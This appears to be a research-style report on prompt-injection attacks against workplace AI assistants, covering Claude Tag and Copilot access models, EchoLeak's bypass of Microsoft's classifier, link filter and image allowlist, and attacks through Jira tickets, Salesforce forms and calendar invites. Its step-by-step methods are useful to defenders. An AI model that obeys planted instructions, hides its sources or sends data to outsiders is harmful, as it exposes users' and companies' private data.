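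Slack's content safety filters, which block "prompt attacks" by default, would probably have helped less. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes them as analysing users' queries, and the developer in PromptArmor's demonstration had typed only an ordinary question. Administrators can also turn the filters off while keeping the other safeguards.

Slackbot can also do more than Slack AI could in 2024, when the attack had to end with a link on the employee's screen. If an employee connects a Google or Outlook account and administrators allow it, Slackbot can draft and send email on the employee's behalf. More functions will follow, and where Slackbot is enabled they will arrive automatically, although some, such as web search, have a separate switch. A workspace's primary owner can prevent new AI features from switching on automatically, but Slack notes that this setting does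 not apply to Slackbot.

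## Where do guests and partner organisations stand?

Guests and partner users have access to only part of a workspace, which places them between PromptArmor's attacker, who was a full member, and a stranger with a hostile PDF, who has no account. A designer on a six-month contract might have a guest account that opens only the project X channel, while an engineer at a supplier might use a channel shared by the two companies. In Microsoft Teams these are separate kinds of access. According to Microsoft, guests can't join shared channels, and partner users can join them only after administrators at both companies have linked the two organisations.

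### Commanding, reading and writing

An assistant in a channel can give a participant three powers. Someone who can give it commands can use whatever access it has. Someone who can read its answers learns whatever it puts in them, and needs no other way to get that information out. Someone who can write text that it reads may be able to influence what it does for another person, which is called indirect prompt injection.

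Products often restrict who can ask the assistant questions, but not who can read its answers or write messages it may use. Microsoft offers a preview version of Copilot that people can add to a Teams group chat. Only people with a Copilot licence can ask it questions, but everyone in the chat can read the answers. Copilot can also use the chat's history, including messages from people without a licence.

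### How Claude Tag gets its access

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works in Slack channels under an agent identity. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for not using the permissions of the person who asks. The assistant may still be working long after that person logs off, and several people may direct the same task, so it is unclear whose permissions should apply. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes a colleague adding an instruction to a running task by replying in the thread, without mentioning Claude again.

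An administrator collects credentials, code repositories and instructions into a bundle and attaches it to the whole organisation, a workspace or a single channel. Each channel also inherits the bundles attached to its workspace and organisation. When Claude contacts an outside service, a proxy adds the credential at the edge of the network, so Claude never sees it. Planted text therefore can't make Claude reveal the credential, but it might still make Claude use it.

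Under this arrangement, a channel member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it, as long as the channel's bundle covers it. Anthropic calls this unusual but considers it necessary for assistants that serve a whole team.

Channel membership is thus now part of access control. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns that everyone who joins a public channel can use any bundle attached to it. Most workspaces let members join public channels freely, so Anthropic advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels. Administrators can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern. Anyone who can rename a channel can then make its name match, and if Claude is in that channel, Claude gains the bundle's access there.

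The security company Tenable raised the access model with Anthropic on June 30, 2026, through a vulnerability-reporting service. Anthropic explained the design the same day and later passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to its product team. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) treats the model as something for administrators to configure carefully, not as a flaw to be patched. It recommends reviewing bundles and channel membership together, controlling who can invite people, and using individual permissions where the task allows.

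Tenable also says that inviting someone to a channel gives them no new permissions. This is true of the person's own accounts, so a contractor still can't open the repository directly. But if the contractor can ask Claude to read the repository and post what it finds, they can learn the contents anyway.

Pluto Security, another security company, tested these boundaries in a live workspace in July. Its report *Inside Claude Tag* found that a person outside a private channel could not get Claude to disclose the channel's messages through history, search or memory, even by giving the channel's exact identifier. However, any member of a channel could use the credentials attached to it. The company's *Securing Claude Tag* adds that the setup screen recommended covering the whole workspace instead of one channel. An administrator who accepted this could let many more people use a credential than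 the work required.

### What guests and partner companies can do with Claude Tag

By default, Claude stays silent in channels with guests, a setting called Restrict. According to Anthropic's documentation in early December 2026, administrators can choose Channel only or Full access instead.

While a guest is present under Channel only, Claude loses everything it inherits from the workspace or organisation, including credentials, repositories, instructions and shared memory. It keeps whatever an administrator attached directly to the channel, and guests can have it use those connectors and repositories. They can also ask it to change the channel's saved notes, which it consults in later conversations, but they can't approve permission requests or stop a session. If a guest joins while Claude is working with fuller access, the next message from a member restarts the conversation with reduced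 access.

Only an owner of the organisation's Claude account can choose full access, which lets Claude keep the access it inherits. Even then, Claude won't search the workspace or read other channels while a guest is present, because the results could include material the guest isn't allowed to see.

In July, Anthropic excluded Claude from all channels shared with another company, and no setting could override this. By December, Claude was still off in these channels by default, but administrators could turn it on. Two settings allow this, and under either one, Claude's access there never exceeds the Channel only level.

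Once Claude is on in a shared channel, people from the other company can give it instructions and read its answers. They can also have it use any connector attached directly to the channel, including one that an administrator attached before sharing the channel. A supplier's staff can therefore use, through Claude, a credential chosen for ten colleagues. Anthropic advises administrators to check a channel's bundles and notes before sharing it.

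The same setting applies to guests and partner companies. An administrator who selects "Channel only" for a whole workspace, perhaps to help its contractors, also turns Claude on in the workspace's shared channels, except those with their own stricter setting. If someone who isn't a full member adds Claude to a shared channel that has no setting of its own, that channel's setting becomes "Restrict".

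Administrators can also limit who may give instructions to Claude. On the Enterprise plan, they can require each person to have an account in the organisation and a role that permits its use. When this limit is on, Claude refuses requests from partner users. Every built-in role includes the permission, so to exclude particular account holders, an administrator has to give them a custom role without it. On the smaller Team plan, administrators can require an account in the organisation, but the requirement doesn't always apply in shared channels. Anthropic tells Team customers to turn Claude off in those channels if they want to prevent its use.

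No plan offers a separate list of permitted users for one channel. If thirty people are in a channel and only five should use a sensitive credential, the simplest solution is usually to move the credential to a private channel with those five people.

### Posts from people who may not give commands

Someone an administrator has barred from giving Claude instructions can still write text that Claude reads. A barred member who mentions Claude gets a private refusal. But if they reply in a thread that a permitted colleague started, Claude receives the reply, marked as coming from someone who can't use the assistant. According to Anthropic, Claude can read the reply as context but doesn't act on it.

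In July, by contrast, Anthropic withheld the text of these replies, so Claude could see only that a message had arrived. The newer arrangement lets Claude follow a discussion in which a barred colleague supplies a useful fact. The drawback is that security now depends partly on the model's judgement, because marked text, unlike withheld text, can influence it. Ye and colleagues found that the models they examined relied far more on a passage's style than on its label.

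Guests and partner users can give Claude commands where an administrator has enabled this. Unless Claude is already part of the thread, their messages count as requests only if they mention Claude, and otherwise serve as context.

A false claim in a barred member's post could mislead even a model that handled the marks perfectly, because the model is supposed to use such posts as information.

In Pluto Security's tests, Claude also treated planted commands differently from planted information. It refused every instruction the testers planted in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository files, and it required confirmation from the actual requester before taking actions with outside effects. But when the testers saved a harmless invented fact to memory in one public channel, Claude later repeated it to a different user in another channel without being asked about it. Pluto Security warns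 that its attacks were not exhaustive and that the model may respond differently from one attempt to the next. The testers also examined the product as it was in July.

Until August, a small classifier judged each new message on its own to decide whether Claude should act without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) explains that Claude now considers messages from across the channel, which made it roughly 30% better at deciding when to respond. In the company's example, one engineer has a theory about a bug and another posts evidence for it. Neither asks for help, but Claude connects the two messages and starts investigating. A misleading post could presumably also help prompt Claude to act, even if its author has no right to make requests. Members can turn off automatic replies for a channel.

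The Restrict setting also leaves a guest's old posts in place. Once the last guest has left a channel, Claude works normally there again and can read the channel's history. When a member asks a question in a channel without guests, Claude by default searches public channels across the workspace, including those it has never joined. A contractor's post could therefore enter Claude's context months after the contract ended. This risk is inferred from the product's documented behaviour, not from a reported attack. Administrators can reduce it by limiting the search to channels Claude is in.

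### One person's permissions or a shared identity

Delegated access and agent identity protect against different attackers. Under delegated access, the assistant can reach everything the person asking can open, while under an agent identity it can reach everything an administrator has made available in the channel.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project manager can open 40,000 files, of which 200 concern project X. The project channel includes a contractor who can open only ten of those 200. If planted text takes control of the assistant while it is answering the manager, it can reach up to 40,000 files under delegated access, but only 200 under an agent identity limited to the project. However, the agent identity also lets the contractor's own requests reach all 200 project files, compared with ten under delegated access.

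A narrow agent identity therefore protects better against a stranger's text, while delegated access protects better against a curious colleague. The first advantage disappears if the administrator attaches a credential that opens all 40,000 files, because any of the 30 people could then use it. For this reason, Tenable recommends giving each channel only the access it needs. Anthropic partly disagrees, saying that the teams getting the most from Claude grant generous access from the start, although in the same article it advises starting with a few channels and extending access one deliberate step at a time.

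Anthropic also argues that a shared channel can't give people access to someone's private documents because the assistant uses no personal credentials, but this depends on how the administrator connects each service. Tenable found that for some services, such as Google Drive, the bundle reuses the login of the administrator who made the connection. If that is the administrator's everyday account, the channel may gain access to documents that nobody meant to share. Pluto Security recommends creating a separate account for Claude in each service, with only the permissions it needs.

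Under an agent identity, the security team can cut off the assistant's access by revoking its accounts. But the connected service records Claude's account, not the person who made the request, so investigators have to match the service's log with the Slack conversation. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's network log left out traffic to code repositories and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, including some of the most consequential actions.

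Claude Tag has since begun to combine the access models. According to Anthropic, Claude can now use an employee's own connectors for a task in a channel if the employee approves first. That work runs with the employee's permissions, while requests from other people in the thread still use the channel's access. Anthropic designed Claude to treat those people's posts as information for the task, not as instructions. Once the employee approves, Claude has access to private material while working in a thread where others can write.

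In June Anthropic also announced plans for an optional check that would allow an action only if both the channel's access and the requester's own permissions covered it. The contractor in the example would get ten files. Planted text that took over the manager's request could still expose the 200 files the manager is entitled to read, but no others. Scheduled jobs would also need a rule about whose permissions to check, since nobody is making the request.

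### How Microsoft Teams treats guests

Copilot in Teams group chats uses delegated access, so it can draw on documents that the person asking can open but other participants can't. When it does, it first shows the answer privately to the person who asked, who can approve it for the whole chat or reject it. A hurried employee may approve too much. The preview also doesn't prevent a participant's message from influencing the answer, because Copilot has already read the chat by the time the preview appears.

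Microsoft has a separate channel agent, which answers questions about a Teams channel's conversations, plans and meetings. In January 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) reported that the agent refused to answer anyone while a guest or an external member belonged to the channel. This is close to Claude Tag's default, but the article described no setting to relax the restriction. The article called the restriction a deal breaker because the organisations most likely to pay for Copilot usually have guests or shared channels.

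Microsoft is more permissive in meetings. When two organisations have linked their systems and given each other's people member-level access, Microsoft by default lets those with a licence use Copilot in the host's meetings. An administrator who has seen the channel agent refuse to answer in front of a guest therefore can't assume that Copilot will also refuse when someone from a partner organisation joins a meeting.

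## How can an outsider steal data by sending an email?

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a stranger copy internal data to their own server by sending one email. Aim called it EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. PromptArmor had only predicted that someone without an account could attack Slack AI, but Aim's research team, Aim Labs, built a working attack from outside and reported it to Microsoft.

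### The attacker's position

Copilot answers only people inside the organisation, so the attacker could not question it or see its replies. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the published material, lists the attack's assumptions. The attacker can email an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally for ordinary work, and Copilot can read that employee's mail and files. The email must also pass the organisation's spam filter, which is plausible because it is plain text with no malicious attachment.

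Itay Ravia's report for Aim Labs (2025) adds that the sender's address made no difference, so the attacker didn't have to impersonate a colleague or a known supplier.

Copilot already met two of Willison's three conditions for data theft because it had access to private data and read email from strangers. Aim worked mostly on the third, a way to send the data out.

### Why four safeguards failed

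Microsoft had expected such attacks, and its first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to catch planted instructions before they reach the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as a request to the employee who received it, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Business email is full of requests, so the classifier had little to distinguish this one from ordinary mail. Aim Labs considers such emails very hard to detect, though not impossible, and says there are too few good examples of real injections for training classifiers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian later found much the same weakness in Meta's detectors.

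Once the model was following the email, Aim had it write a link with the stolen data in the web address, as PromptArmor had done with Slack AI. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link. The formatting language Copilot uses allows others, and the program that displayed the answer accepted them. At this stage the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

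Aim then replaced the link with an image. A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, so it sends the request carrying the data without a click from the user. The filter missed the image for the same reason it had missed the link, but a third safeguard stopped the request. Microsoft let the browser load images only from a list of approved servers, and the attacker's was not on it.

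Most of the approved places were Microsoft's own services, and Aim searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It found another in Teams that didn't require an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, which the list allowed, and that server then contacted the attacker's, which the list did not control.

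The remaining safeguard was the list of sources that Copilot gives with an answer, which could have led a suspicious employee to the stranger's email. The email asked its reader not to mention it, citing compliance, and Copilot left it off the list. An attacker who controls what the model writes can also control the sources it names, unless other software compiles the list. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed, at most, what looked like a broken image.

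Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and technology chief, told Fortune that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points but failed because AI is so unpredictable and offers so many openings (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). His explanation fits the classifier and the missing citation better than it fits the other two failures, an incomplete link filter and an approved server that forwards requests, which are familiar faults in web software. Programmers can fully repair such faults, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair prompt injection. If the link filter had recognised every form of link and image, no data would have left by Aim's routes even if Copilot had followed the email's instructions.

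### How one email can match many questions

A planted email does nothing until Copilot retrieves it, and an outsider rarely knows what an employee will ask. Aim's solution was to write a long email covering many subjects, a technique it calls RAG spraying. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering questions from retrieved text.)

To explain why this works, Aim Labs assumes a common type of search system, which divides long documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. These numbers act like coordinates on a map, with passages about similar subjects close together. The system converts the employee's question in the same way and retrieves the nearest passages. A short email about one subject occupies a single point, so only questions near that point retrieve it, while a long email becomes many passages,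 each at its own point.

Aim wrote each part of its email about a different subject that almost any employer deals with, such as leave or induction for new staff, and repeated the instructions in every part. Whichever part the search selected would then include the full instructions. An attacker could get a similar effect by sending many short emails.

In the previous invented example, a planted text came up for 2% of questions, and the risk of theft was about 4.4% for an employee who asked 100 questions. If the email had 20 passages, each of which came up for a different 2% of questions, Copilot would retrieve some part of the email for 40% of questions. With the other figures unchanged, the risk would rise to about 57%.

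Real gains may be smaller. The organisation's own documents on induction and leave compete for the same questions, and ordinary hostile text was never retrieved in Chang and colleagues' tests. Aim says that its email was retrieved for questions on various topics, but does not say how often. Aim did not know how Copilot's search worked internally. It had considered small spelling changes, which can move a passage a long way on the map while leaving it readable to the model, but it could not tune them without knowing which conversion method Microsoft used.

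Members have an advantage because they know what their colleagues are likely to ask. Spraying reduces that advantage, because an outsider who covers the subjects common to all employers doesn't need to know this.

### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim Labs called the central step in EchoLeak an LLM (large language model) scope violation. This means that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was the stranger's email and the trusted data was everything else in Copilot's context. The email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive item in that data, so the attacker did not need to know what the employee had stored.

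Aim Labs compares this to a program with few rights using a more powerful program to reach protected files, as in Hardy's story of the compiler. It argues that the narrower name is useful because it gives defenders something specific to look for. Its precedent is the buffer overflow, a family of flaws in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once programmers had singled out one type, the stack overflow, they could build a protection against it. Similarly, a defence against scope violations would look for outside text that causes the model to use inside data, without having to decide whether an email contains a command.

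The word "consent" is hard to apply here. If a supplier emails to ask for the new delivery date and the employee tells Copilot to draft a reply, an outsider's text leads the model to internal data, as the employee wants. A defence would have to infer from the employee's request which data the supplier may have. Aim sells a product that it says blocks scope violations, so it has a commercial interest in the category.

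Some descriptions of the term are misleading. Goldman, for example, explains it as tricking a model into reaching or exposing data beyond what it has authority to handle. In this attack, Copilot had authority to read everything it read, because the employee did, but the employee had not agreed to send any of it to a stranger.

The amount at risk also depended on what the employee had asked Copilot. According to Aim Labs, EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the documents retrieved for the question, and details loaded in advance such as the user's name. This is less than the whole mailbox, but an employee who had spent the morning discussing an acquisition with Copilot could have lost much more than the policy document that a question about leave might have exposed.

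Willison sees EchoLeak as an extension of data thefts that researchers had already shown in about a dozen products. Aim replies, in effect, that the earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the assistant to the hostile content or could take only certain data. EchoLeak had neither limit, which makes it the clearest case of an attack by a complete outsider.

### From the report to the fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, found the flaw in January 2025, and reported it to Microsoft that month. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems around the flaw in May, according to Gruss's account in Goldman. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its research until the fix was complete, and both companies made the flaw public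 on June 11.

Gruss called five months very long for a flaw of this kind. The delay was partly because the problem was so new that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral write of "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with that timetable. Slack, by comparison, released its fix in six days.

Microsoft told Fortune that Aim's report had let it deal with the problem before any customers were affected. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. These statements probably all rest on what Microsoft could see. Employees would have had little to report, since the attack hid its source and needed no click. Microsoft was more able to find traces because the final request passed through its Teams service, but it did not explain in its statement to Fortune what it had checked.

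Aim also thinks organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk before the fix, because it knew of no setting that would have protected them. This is compatible with Microsoft's statement, which is about who suffered harm rather than who was exposed.

### Is "zero-click" accurate?

The final version of EchoLeak didn't require anyone to click anything, but the email in the mailbox had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a question.

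Accounts differ on whether the victim had to do anything for the attack to work. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that it worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever". Goldman describes Copilot scanning mail in the background and obeying the hidden instructions, which suggests that the email's arrival was enough. But Aim's explanation of spraying is about matching the email to employees' questions, and in Reddy and Gujral's sequence the employee asks Copilot something before any data leaves. Aim wrote more cautiously in its report that the attack did not depend on any specific behaviour by the victim. TechRadar hedged in *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* by putting "almost" in brackets before "any user interaction".

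The label is still justified because an employee could set off EchoLeak by asking Copilot a sensible question that had nothing to do with the stranger's email. Staff training would not have helped, short of telling people to stop using Copilot. In the Slack AI attack, by contrast, a careful employee could have declined to click the link.

But an employee who never opened Copilot was safe from EchoLeak, and frequent use gave the attacker more chances. "No click and no mistake" would therefore describe the attack better than "no interaction".

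Security teams rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its newest version, 4.0, classes the user interaction an attack needs as none, passive or active, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Active interaction means that the user deliberately does something specific with the vulnerable system and the attacker's material. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary. An employee who asks Copilot about leave does so deliberately but doesn't choose to involve the stranger's email, so "passive" seems the closest match, though not an exact one.

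Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Microsoft used for EchoLeak, offers only two values for user interaction, "none" and "required". FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, tells scorers to ask whether the attacker can succeed alone or whether another user, "or user-initiated process", must take part. An employee's question to Copilot starts a process, so a scorer who reads this literally could choose "required". Microsoft and NIST both chose "none".

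Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data without any user interaction, and gives zero-click attacks as the example.

### Comparing attackers by severity score

A CVSS 3.1 base score runs from 0 to 10 and comes from eight ratings of a flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the official record, shows Microsoft's score of 9.3 and the ratings behind it. The table below lists these ratings with their usual abbreviations. FIRST assigns a number to each rating except scope, which determines the version of the formula used.

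| Rating | Microsoft's choice for EchoLeak | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed: the harm extends beyond the component with the flaw | – |
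| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (I), meaning unwanted changes to data | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability (A) | None | 0 |

The formula first combines the three kinds of loss:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

For a flaw with changed scope, it turns this into an impact figure:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 4.717

The first four ratings give a figure for how easy the attack is:

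8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

Multiplying the sum of the two figures by 1.08 gives a score of about 9.293. FIRST rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3, the score on the record.

The score would be lower if the attack required an account or a click from the employee. If the attacker needed an ordinary account, the privileges number would fall from 0.85 to 0.68, lowering the ease figure to 3.110 and the score to 8.5. If the employee had to click, the user interaction number would fall from 0.85 to 0.62, lowering the ease figure to 2.835 and the score to 8.2. With both requirements, the ease figure would be 2.268 and the score would be 7.6.

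NIST scored EchoLeak separately and gave it 7.5. It agreed with Microsoft about how easy the attack was, but judged that the harm stayed within one security boundary and did not affect data integrity. The last column below shows the same calculation with NIST's ratings.

| What the attack needs | Example | Score with Microsoft's harm ratings | Score with NIST's harm ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account, no click | EchoLeak in its final form | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
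| An account | A member's planted text that sends data out through an image | 8.5 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |
| A click | EchoLeak's earlier version, with a link | 8.2 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |
| An account and a click | PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI, if the harm were equal | 7.6 (high) | 5.7 (medium) |

With Microsoft's harm ratings, a flaw scores as critical (9.0 or higher) only if an outsider can exploit it without a click. EchoLeak's severity therefore depends on whether it is truly "zero-click", because a scorer who counted the employee's question as interaction would give it 8.2, which is high rather than critical.

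Microsoft's score is weak evidence that requiring a click hinders an attacker more than requiring an account. The click requirement lowers the score only slightly more, and the two reductions are equal with NIST's ratings. The gap between 8.5 and 8.2 is also smaller than the deviations of up to half a point from the intended severity bands that FIRST accepted when it designed the formula.

Published scores for different flaws are even harder to compare. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which let an attacker steal emails and files if an employee clicked a link. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft scored it 6.5, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The need for a click accounts for only the first 1.1 points of that gap. The other 1.7 arise because Microsoft rated SearchLeak's scope as unchanged and its integrity loss as none, as NIST had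 done for EchoLeak. Microsoft still labelled SearchLeak critical.

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that SearchLeak received a severity score of 7.5 in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026) lists the ratings behind that score, which classify the attack as requiring no user interaction, even though the victim had to click. A security team that prioritized its work by these ratings would treat SearchLeak as just as easy to carry out as EchoLeak.

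### What the score leaves out

The score hardly reflects how many people could attempt an attack. In a company with 3,000 employees, an attack that needs a member's account is open to those employees and anyone who takes over one of their accounts, while EchoLeak was open to anyone who could email an employee. With Microsoft's ratings, that difference changes the score by 0.8 points.

FIRST gives remote attacks a higher score, partly because more people can attempt them. But it tells scorers to choose "network" even when the attacker must already be inside the company's network, so a member and a stranger get the same rating. The privileges rating would probably also be the same, "low", for a guest confined to one channel and a member with access to most of the workspace. The formula doesn't include how easily the organisation could identify either of them.

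The score also barely reflects whether Copilot will retrieve the email. Microsoft rated the attack's complexity as low, which means an attacker can expect repeated success. But retrieval depends on what the employee asks and which other documents match, and the attacker controls neither. Rating complexity as high for this reason would lower the complexity value from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score from 9.3 to 7.5. Spraying supports the low rating, but Aim published no success rate that would settle the matter.

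In the official record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked EchoLeak as automatable, which is relevant to how easily one attacker could repeat it against many organisations. GCVE also lists an automatic forecast, dated November 2026, that gives about a 7% chance of someone observing attempts to exploit EchoLeak in the following 30 days. Microsoft had closed the flaw some 18 months earlier, so any attempts should fail.

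The base score will stay at 9.3, because FIRST designed it not to change over time. A separate calculation accounts for fixes, but a complete official fix lowers the result by only 5%. Such a small reduction makes sense for software that each customer has to update, since many will be slow to do so, but less sense for Copilot, where Microsoft's fix reached every customer at once.

In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, with the same eight ratings and the same severity score of 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). The entry does not describe the attack, but Microsoft again judged that the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything.

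## What else can an outsider put in front of the assistant?

EchoLeak arrived as an email, but in 2025 and 2026 security researchers also attacked workplace assistants through support tickets, web forms, calendar invitations, shared documents, uploaded files and links. The attacks differ most in how much an employee has to do. Tickets, forms and invitations arrive without an employee's help, so the employee only has to use the assistant for ordinary work. Someone may have to upload a stranger's file, and someone has to click a link.

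### A support ticket

Companies use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to handle customers' requests. Customers submit tickets through a web portal, and support staff answer them from inside the workspace. In 2025 Atlassian introduced a connector that lets AI models work with these tickets and with pages in Confluence, its software for shared documents.

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of Cato Networks, a network security company, demonstrated an attack by someone who could only submit a ticket. The attacker put instructions for the model in the ticket, and a support engineer later had Anthropic's Claude process it through Atlassian's MCP connector. Claude followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the attacker could read it.

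An assistant that answers customers has to be able to write in their tickets, so the data left through the normal reply channel. The attacker needed no web server, and a filter that looks for suspicious web addresses would have found nothing. The attacker also didn't have to guess what an employee would ask. Support staff deal with tickets all day, so if they use an assistant to do it, the model is almost certain to read the planted text.

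In the demonstration, a human engineer processed the ticket, but Waizel and colleagues note that a bot or an automatic integration could do this instead. The attack would then need no employee's help.

They also describe a longer attack, which they did not carry out. The attacker takes over an email account at a partner company that is allowed to submit feature requests, and sends a request containing instructions. When a product manager uses the assistant to answer the request, the assistant adds a comment to every open task in Jira, Atlassian's software for tracking work. The comment links to a fake internal page. A tester opens the page the next day, and it installs malware on the tester's computer.

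The first half of this scenario resembles what the team demonstrated, except that the assistant spreads a message instead of stealing data. Employees would probably trust the link because it appears in their own task list. The second half is less certain. Opening a web page does not normally install anything, so the attacker would need another flaw or another mistake by the tester.

Cato's article mentions no response from Atlassian and no fix. It describes the problem as one that could affect any company whose assistant reads outside requests and acts with an employee's permissions. A company can reduce the risk by blocking the connector from creating or editing anything, or by requiring approval first, though its support staff would lose some of the convenience they wanted.

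Tickets can also reach people outside the support team. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes a set of attacks that Zenity, an AI security company, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. One of them used a Jira ticket to attack Cursor, an assistant for programmers. If a programmer had connected Cursor to Jira, a hostile ticket could make Cursor collect passwords and keys and send them to the attacker. Zenity found hundreds of company setups that automatically open Jira tickets from incoming email, so a stranger might not need the portal. Zenity listed the Cursor attack among the problems that vendors had declined to fix.

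### A web form

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and Einstein is its assistant. Salesforce records customers' support requests as "cases". A company can have Salesforce create a case from each email sent to its support address or each entry in a form on its website. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* points out that many companies put such forms on public pages that require no login.

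Salesforce had designed Einstein to resist planted text. Unlike most assistants, Einstein used ordinary program code to display search results, and the model did not read them at that point. This made the assistant less useful but appeared to rule out indirect prompt injection, because the model would not see the text in a customer's case.

Zenity found that the protection lasted only until the employee's next question, when the model read the search results that were still in the conversation. Zenity calls these delayed instructions "prompt mines" and says that one could take effect up to five turns after the search that brought it in.

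The model received only the subject line of each case, which Salesforce limited to 255 characters. Zenity got around this limit by splitting the instructions across four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three results but kept the others in the conversation, so the employee might never see the hostile cases. Zenity did not think the limit was a deliberate safeguard.

For the final demonstration, Zenity assumed that an administrator had given Einstein a function for updating customers' contact details. An employee asked for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about, and Einstein replaced the contact details of every customer. Einstein had no functions of this kind by default, so a company that used it only to look things up was not exposed to this version of the attack.

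The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* explains what an attacker could gain from the change. In the version shown at Black Hat, the new email addresses all belonged to a domain the attacker controlled, and each encoded the customer's original address. The company's future messages would go to the attacker, who could tell which customer each one was for. The assistant did not have to send any data out during the attack, because employees would send it later in ordinary emails.

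Zenity and Salesforce gave different accounts of the fix. Zenity wrote that Salesforce already knew of the problem but had given no date for a fix, and that the attack still worked when Zenity published its post. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed "the specific issue" on July 11, 2025, and that nobody could exploit it any longer. Both statements could be accurate if Zenity last tested the attack before that date. Salesforce's statement covers the attack Zenity reported, but not necessarily every attack that uses a follow-up question.

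Salesforce continued to add protections, according to its *Security Advisories*. One notice, dated August 14, 2025, concerns prompt injection in Einstein and in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. In another, the company says Agentforce's standard actions will ask for confirmation more often, and advises customers to require confirmation for sensitive actions they build themselves. A confirmation step would have given the employee in Zenity's test a chance to refuse the change to customers' details.

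Researchers reported a second web-form attack, ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the attack used a sales enquiry form whose description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, so the attacker didn't have to split the instructions. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent could put customers' email addresses into a request for an image on the attacker's server.

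Salesforce allowed images only from approved addresses, but the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered it and received the data there, as Willison describes. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted addresses. The link restriction took effect on September 8, six weeks after the report.

### A calendar invitation or a shared document

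A meeting invitation puts text in someone else's calendar. Gemini, Google's assistant, reads the titles, times, participants and descriptions of a user's events so it can answer questions about their schedule. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes the security company Miggo as saying that this automatic reading made its attack possible.

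In Miggo's attack, the attacker sent an employee a calendar invitation with instructions in the description. According to The Hacker News, nothing happened until the employee asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the employee's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the employee a harmless answer.

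Miggo says that under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it. Those settings matter more for an outsider than for a colleague, because companies commonly let colleagues see more of each other's calendars than strangers can. Anyone may be able to send an invitation, so Miggo's account is stronger evidence that an outsider could start the attack than that any outsider could read the result.

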